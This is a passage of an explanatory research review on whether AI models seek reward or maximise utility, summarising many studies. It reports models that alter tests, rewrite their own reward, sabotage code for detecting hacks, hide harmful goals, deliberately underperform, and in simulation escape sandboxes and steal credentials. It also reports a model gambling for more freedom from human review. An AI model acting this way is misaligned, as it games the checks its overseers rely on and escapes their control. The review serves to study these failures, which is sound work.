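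### Many influences instead of one goal

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, a proposal about how reward shapes both people and AI systems. A shard is a piece of processing that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active only in certain situations. A household robot might have one shard that responds to rubbish, another to a low battery and a third to requests. If someone asks for tea while there is rubbish on the floor, two shards prompt different actions, and the robot's choice depends on which shard is stronger in that setting. Because their relative strength can vary between settings, a utility function that fits the robot's choices in the kitchen may not fit its choices in the garden.

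Shard theory is compatible with some pressure towards expected utility. Shards that can predict their conflicts might later settle into a compromise, which would bring the system closer to having a single ranking of outcomes. The theory doesn't predict how far this would go, and it is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to count the shards in a network.

Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, had already made a narrower point about agents that plan, remarking that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk as if" such agents plan to maximise future reward. In his account, the agent chooses plans with high learned value estimates, and reward only trains those estimates. The agent may start to pursue the reward signal if it learns what the signal is and its estimates assign value to it. Turner thinks Byrnes was too kind, and that many experts really do believe these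 agents plan to maximise future reward.

### Planners need something to score their plans

Byrnes's planner has a component that scores possible futures, which is fairly close to what the mechanism claim describes. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues that any capable planner will need such a component and have to learn it.

Suppose engineers tried to write a utility function by hand for a machine meant to make as many paperclips as possible. If the function scored what the machine's cameras show, the machine would get a higher score by staring at paperclips than by looking away to make more. If it scored the machine's internal model of the world, the engineers would have to know in advance how a future system will represent paperclips, and the function could break whenever the system revised its model. Millidge concludes that such systems will have to learn a model of reward or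 utility from examples, as they learn everything else.

A learned model has errors, and a planner tends to find them. Suppose the model greatly overrates one plan in every thousand. Someone who considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one of these, but a planner that searches 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. Millidge thinks this limits how coherently a system can pursue its goal, because very thorough planning exploits noise in the scoring. If he is right, advanced planners will partly fit the mechanism claim. They will compute with an explicit score, but it will be approximate and change with experience, unlike the fixed utility function that Omohundro expected AI systems to write down and protect.

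### Models that already know about reward

Turner has since withdrawn an argument that assumed a system's goals would form early in training, before it knew anything about reward. A language model has already read about rewards, graders and machines that seek reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it is more like the robot that expected a reward. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it unprompted.

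*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also points out that working out which outputs the automated grader will score highly is a good strategy in almost any training environment, so more training should make models more likely to discover it. During training, a model that uses this strategy may behave exactly like one that does what its developers intend, in which case the training process has nothing to correct.

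Three explanations of a trained system's behaviour make different predictions once circumstances change:

- Reward-seeking: the system does what it believes will score well, so its behaviour should change when that belief changes.
- A learned proxy: the system pursues something that went with reward in training, and should keep pursuing it after it stops paying.
- A habit tied to context: the system responds to particular cues, and the behaviour should vanish without them even if it would still score well.

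### Coins and cheese

The classic evidence for learned proxies comes from a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues of what they called goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys. After training on levels where keys were scarce, they collected more keys than they could use when keys were plentiful.

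Reward-seeking can't explain this, because the agents passed up reward they could easily have had. But these were small networks whose only input was the game, and they had no way of learning that a training process existed.

Turner and others later looked inside an agent from the same line of work that had learned to find cheese in the top right of a maze. It was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, depending on the situation. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the agent by editing them. The agent did represent a goal internally, as the mechanism claim would suggest, but that goal was one influence among several and not a utility function over outcomes.

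### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed the most direct test so far for large language models. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate, and any difference between the copies' code would show whether the model followed the grader's preference or the leadership's. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

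They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, leadership and an invented EU law, its choices changed comparatively little during training.

A further experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

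| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is good evidence of reward-seeking. If the model had a fixed attachment to finishing tasks or keeping promises, its behavior wouldn't have changed so much with its beliefs about the grader. But the evidence falls short of what Turner meant, since nobody offered the model a reward for leaving the task undone. The method also can't show whether satisfying the grader was an end in itself or a means to something else. The evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

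Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had led them to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. In one experiment, this training raised the grader's influence on coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The same kind of training can therefore produce very different amounts of reward-seeking.

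Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, examined what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same training run. It increasingly discussed how something outside the scenario might score or monitor it, even on tasks where its reasoning got no longer. They call this metagaming. The safety training that followed had very uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming before → after | Misaligned actions before → after |
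|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on a test | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The improvement in the first row may mean that the model stopped thinking about graders, or only that it stopped writing those thoughts down. Written reasoning is also weaker evidence of motive than a change in behaviour, because "to get a high reward" can be a loose way of saying "to do this well".

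Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking at a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports a similar intervention, after which a model gave better answers but scored lower. These models seem to contain representations of a grader that affect their behaviour. This supports a modest form of the motive claim more than it supports the mechanism claim, because a representation of a grader isn't a ranking of outcomes.

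### What a model learns from successful cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that prints the answer a test expects instead of calculating it. A model may learn this trick without any general interest in its score, so reward hacking doesn't prove that a model wants reward, though people often treat it as proof. Altering the scoring itself would be stronger evidence. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, according to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), and tried to hide this in seven of them.

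A model that learns to cheat during training can also start doing harmful things that the training never rewarded. In Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025), researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking in 12% of trials. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide harmful goals in half of its answers.

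Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. The researchers believe that pretraining had taught it to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and that the instruction broke this association. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the study, objects that a remedy that depends on the wording of a prompt does not solve the problem.

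The sabotage doesn't look like reward-seeking, since it had earned the model nothing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests a more natural explanation, which is that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them. Rewarding unauthorised cheating may bring out a worse character. The instruction's effect also supports Turner's account of reward, because the same cheats earned the same rewards but left the model with different dispositions, depending on how it understood what it was doing.

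In a later experiment with a different result, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulations, the resulting model escaped from its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The version they started from had never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

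But the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misaligned action would score well. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current episode. Of all these results, this one comes closest to supporting the motive claim, though the model sought reward only in some situations. Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, suggests that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. To test this, researchers could give the model a task that resembles its hackable training tasks but convince it that cheating would lower its score. A reward-seeker should stop cheating, while a persona that responds to familiar cues might keep cheating.

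In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) ran a simpler test of this kind, training models in an artificial environment with a payoff displayed on the screen. The models learned to chase the displayed number at the expense of the real task, and followed it wherever the researchers moved it. They even gave up safe actions when unsafe ones raised the displayed payoff, then went back to safe ones when the display was hidden. Models that had never seen a display stayed honest. A fixed habit would not have followed the number around, so the number is better described as a learned proxy for reward. Anyone who controls the display could use it to manipulate the model.

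### Cheating without further training

AI systems can also start cheating when nobody is training them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated, while in teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in a shared record that marked it as accepted.

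The models' parameters were fixed, so the experiment shows the agents' dispositions from earlier training. Some of the results look like reward-seeking. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and were not told this. When agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

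But 68% is still high if the agents were only seeking approval. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents learned from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating was allowed. Cheating also depended on the immediate context. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of this therefore looks like a habit tied to context and strengthened by signs of approval. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

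### Teaching reasons

If training often produces narrow habits, developers need to know what produces broader ones. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model on situations much like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

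The first method seems to have taught the model how to act in one kind of situation. What the others taught is less clear. A model that has learned why an action is wrong should avoid it in new situations, but so should one that has learned more about what graders tend to approve of. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by changing the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and checking whether it still behaves well.

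## Whether language models choose like utility maximisers

Researchers can test the behaviour claim on existing systems by giving a language model many choices and checking whether any utility function fits its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely the model was to choose each event.

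### Fitting a utility function

They then gave each event an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for the model's answers not always being the same. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose one event has an average utility of 1.0, another has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference between the averages is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so the model should choose the first event with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The researchers use a computer to find the utilities that best reproduce the observed choices, then check them against choices left out of the fitting.

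The fit improved as models got larger, and circular preferences became rare. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three events circular, but in the largest models the figure was below 1%. The researchers averaged over both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent rather than inconsistent.

Maximising expected utility requires more than a consistent ranking, because the sizes of the utilities must also determine choices about risk. Mazeika and colleagues therefore included lotteries among the options and compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility. The gap shrank as models got larger, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.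 This is good evidence that larger models' stated choices come closer to maximising expected utility, although the gap didn't disappear.

Choices about time fit the theory less well. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Suppose an agent values each sum by dividing it by one plus the number of months it must wait. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, which it values at only $75. But a year earlier it would have valued the same two payments at about $7.69 and $10.71, so it would have planned to wait. An agent that really chose like this would keep changing its mind, and a trader could charge it for doing so.

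Some evidence also bears on the mechanism claim. The researchers could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) identified a pattern of activity in a small Gemma model that correlated with its preferences among gambles. Strengthening this pattern made the model take more risks, and reversing it made the model more cautious. These interventions also changed how risky the model rated everyday acts, such as cheating in an exam. The model's choices therefore depend partly on internal activity that researchers can find and edit, but an attitude to risk is much less than a complete utility function.

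### Improving one option a step at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) thought that a fixed list of options was too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences are circular.

They took 100 of the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had another model write three worse and three better versions of each, making ladders of seven statements. They dropped ladders whose order a separate model couldn't recover. They then compared every statement on every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A ladder and a fixed statement together give a curve of seven percentages, which shows how often the model chose each rung. The curve passes if it never falls:

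| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because the model chose the fifth rung less often than the fourth, although the fifth is better. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 had these pass rates:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
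| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Consistency didn't rise steadily with size, since Mini was more consistent than the full model in both columns. Reasoning improved consistency in all three models, but it lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. The highest pass rate was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could distinguish better rungs from worse ones. When GPT-5.4 compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one about 99% of the time.

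These pass rates understate the models' consistency, because each curve has six steps and one small dip is enough to fail it. If each step independently had a 95% chance of going the right way, only 74% of curves would pass, which is about Mini's pass rate with reasoning.

The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that always rejects the ladder statement, however good that statement becomes, gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, and Ajayi and colleagues found a reliable trend up the ladder in only 58% of them when it used reasoning. For GPT-5.4, reasoning reduced the share of curves with such a trend from 77% to 66%. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from opinions about the fixed statements becoming too firm for any rung to overturn. Such opinions aren't inconsistent, but they give the test fewer chances to detect an inconsistency.

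The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Three events drawn at random from a varied list usually differ a lot in value, so a slightly erratic chooser will seldom show circular preferences among them. Neighbouring rungs differ only a little, so the same chooser will often rank them the wrong way round. The disagreement about the effect of model size is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues compared models that ranged from weak to strong, whereas even the smallest GPT-5.4 model is fairly capable. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size difficult to isolate.

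### Offering models what they prefer

Some of the fitted utilities would be alarming if models acted on them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, much as Omohundro would have expected.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate anything. They fitted utilities for seven models over government policies and over saving different numbers of people of a given nationality or religion, or animals of a given species. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

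The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. If models work harder for outcomes they prefer, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome should usually win.

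Zhou and Ackerman made 8,400 of these comparisons. They also checked whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the work:

| First entry compared with second | First entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or merely "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
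| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. An appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them, and calling the model world-class improved it in ten. The models wrote worse entries for harmful causes, which developers had probably trained them to avoid, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

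The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The models weren't already doing their best, because an appeal for effort easily improved on the results of an ordinary prompt, while the prospect of a preferred outcome did not. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than having no outcome at stake. Reasoning made no difference on the essays, where the researchers tested it.

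This is strong evidence that these stated preferences don't act as incentives for writing well. It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences that guide action. A utility maximiser would write equally well for any outcome if it thought the sponsor was fictional or cared only about serving its user. The harmful outcomes did affect the work, so the models weren't ignoring the promise altogether, but they may have learned to respond to harmful text without weighing its consequences. The researchers also didn't test the latest frontier models. They cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends more than how hard it works.

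### Gambles and the independence axiom

Most people violate the independence axiom in the Allais choices, so it is a natural one to test on models. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that the models complied more often when they reasoned before answering.

Their test of independence was fairly easy, however. In one example, a model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, and gets $10 otherwise. The first option is never worse than the second, and the instructions tell the model to maximise its money, so it can pass by choosing the larger prize. The Allais choices are harder because the larger prize is less likely, so a preference for certainty can affect the answer.

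When Tak and colleagues gave no such instruction, a small Qwen model that reasoned before choosing still chose almost exactly according to expected monetary value. But it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, much as people do in Ellsberg's paradox. This preference could be consistent with expected utility if the model thought the unknown odds were below one half, but not if it also refused to bet on the opposite result.

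Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose, without reasoning first, between investments that differed in average return and risk. All twelve were averse to risk, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive and continuous. But moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original options to the other, though it changed the model's choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. These shifts in preference violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom.

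The most recent evidence comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the guaranteed number of tokens a model could take instead. GPT-4.1 switched to the guaranteed amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. Newer models also gave steadier answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point didn't change when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

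Expected-utility theory does not require neutrality about risk. A model that always switched at 7.6 tokens would satisfy the axioms just as well, like the agent whose utility was the square root of its wealth. The models' steadiness is therefore better evidence of consistency than their neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the certain amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

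The trend has exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average prize was $10, but gave up about 8% of the average for certainty when the average was $10 million. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the certain amounts together or one at a time, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Because every gamble had even odds, the experiment couldn't have revealed the Allais pattern.

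One of their scenarios is more informative about what a model might be maximising. An AI system can either make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Opus 5, offered a guaranteed 14 instead of 34, chose the guarantee, writing that it didn't think "expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize".

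GPT-5.6 Sol's answer looks more like an expected-value maximiser's, but it doesn't show that the model wants autonomy. The model had also maximised tokens when the question was about tokens, so it may tend to treat any number in a question as the utility. That tendency would help predict its behaviour on tasks with a numerical target, but much less on tasks without one.

### Systematic and erratic mistakes

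Choosing between two gambles takes one short calculation. On longer work, models may fail in less orderly ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random blunders. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10, different models might err like this:

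| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 31% |

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. On easy questions, the mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

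The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal.

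This counts against the idea that greater capability automatically produces consistent behaviour, but the amount of erratic error can fall even as its share of the total rises. If a model's error falls from 10 to 4 while the erratic share rises from a half to three-quarters, its erratic error has fallen from 5 to 3. A system with perfectly consistent preferences can also make mistakes on problems it finds hard. Hägele and colleagues used tasks whose scoring they thought rewarded the right thing, and they accept that systematic error could come to dominate where the scoring doesn't, as in the environments where models learned to cheat. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones can manage much longer tasks.

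### What a good fit can establish

Any behaviour fits some utility function, but the fits in these studies are still informative because a function fitted to some of the choices can fail to predict the rest. An accuracy of 0.944 shows that the models' answers follow a stable ranking.

A utility function fitted to a model's answers doesn't show whose ranking it describes. An actor playing a miser could answer thousands of questions about money consistently and still be generous off stage. A language model may be reporting what its training text, or the character it is playing, would favour. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models share training data. Tak and colleagues found that prompting their Qwen model to express fear almost completely stopped it from gambling. The fitted function may therefore describe a model together with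 its prompt. Forecasting what the model will do under other instructions requires knowing how much of the ranking would stay the same.

The fit also gets worse as questions depart from the original forced-choice format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The ranking still helps predict the answer, but much less well than one forced choice predicts another.

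In a more demanding test, researchers would fit the model's utilities in advance, then give it a long task in which different actions make different outcomes more likely, without asking what it prefers. If the fitted utilities predicted its actions, even when the researchers changed the probabilities and the wording, this would support the claim about behaviour much better than stated choices can.
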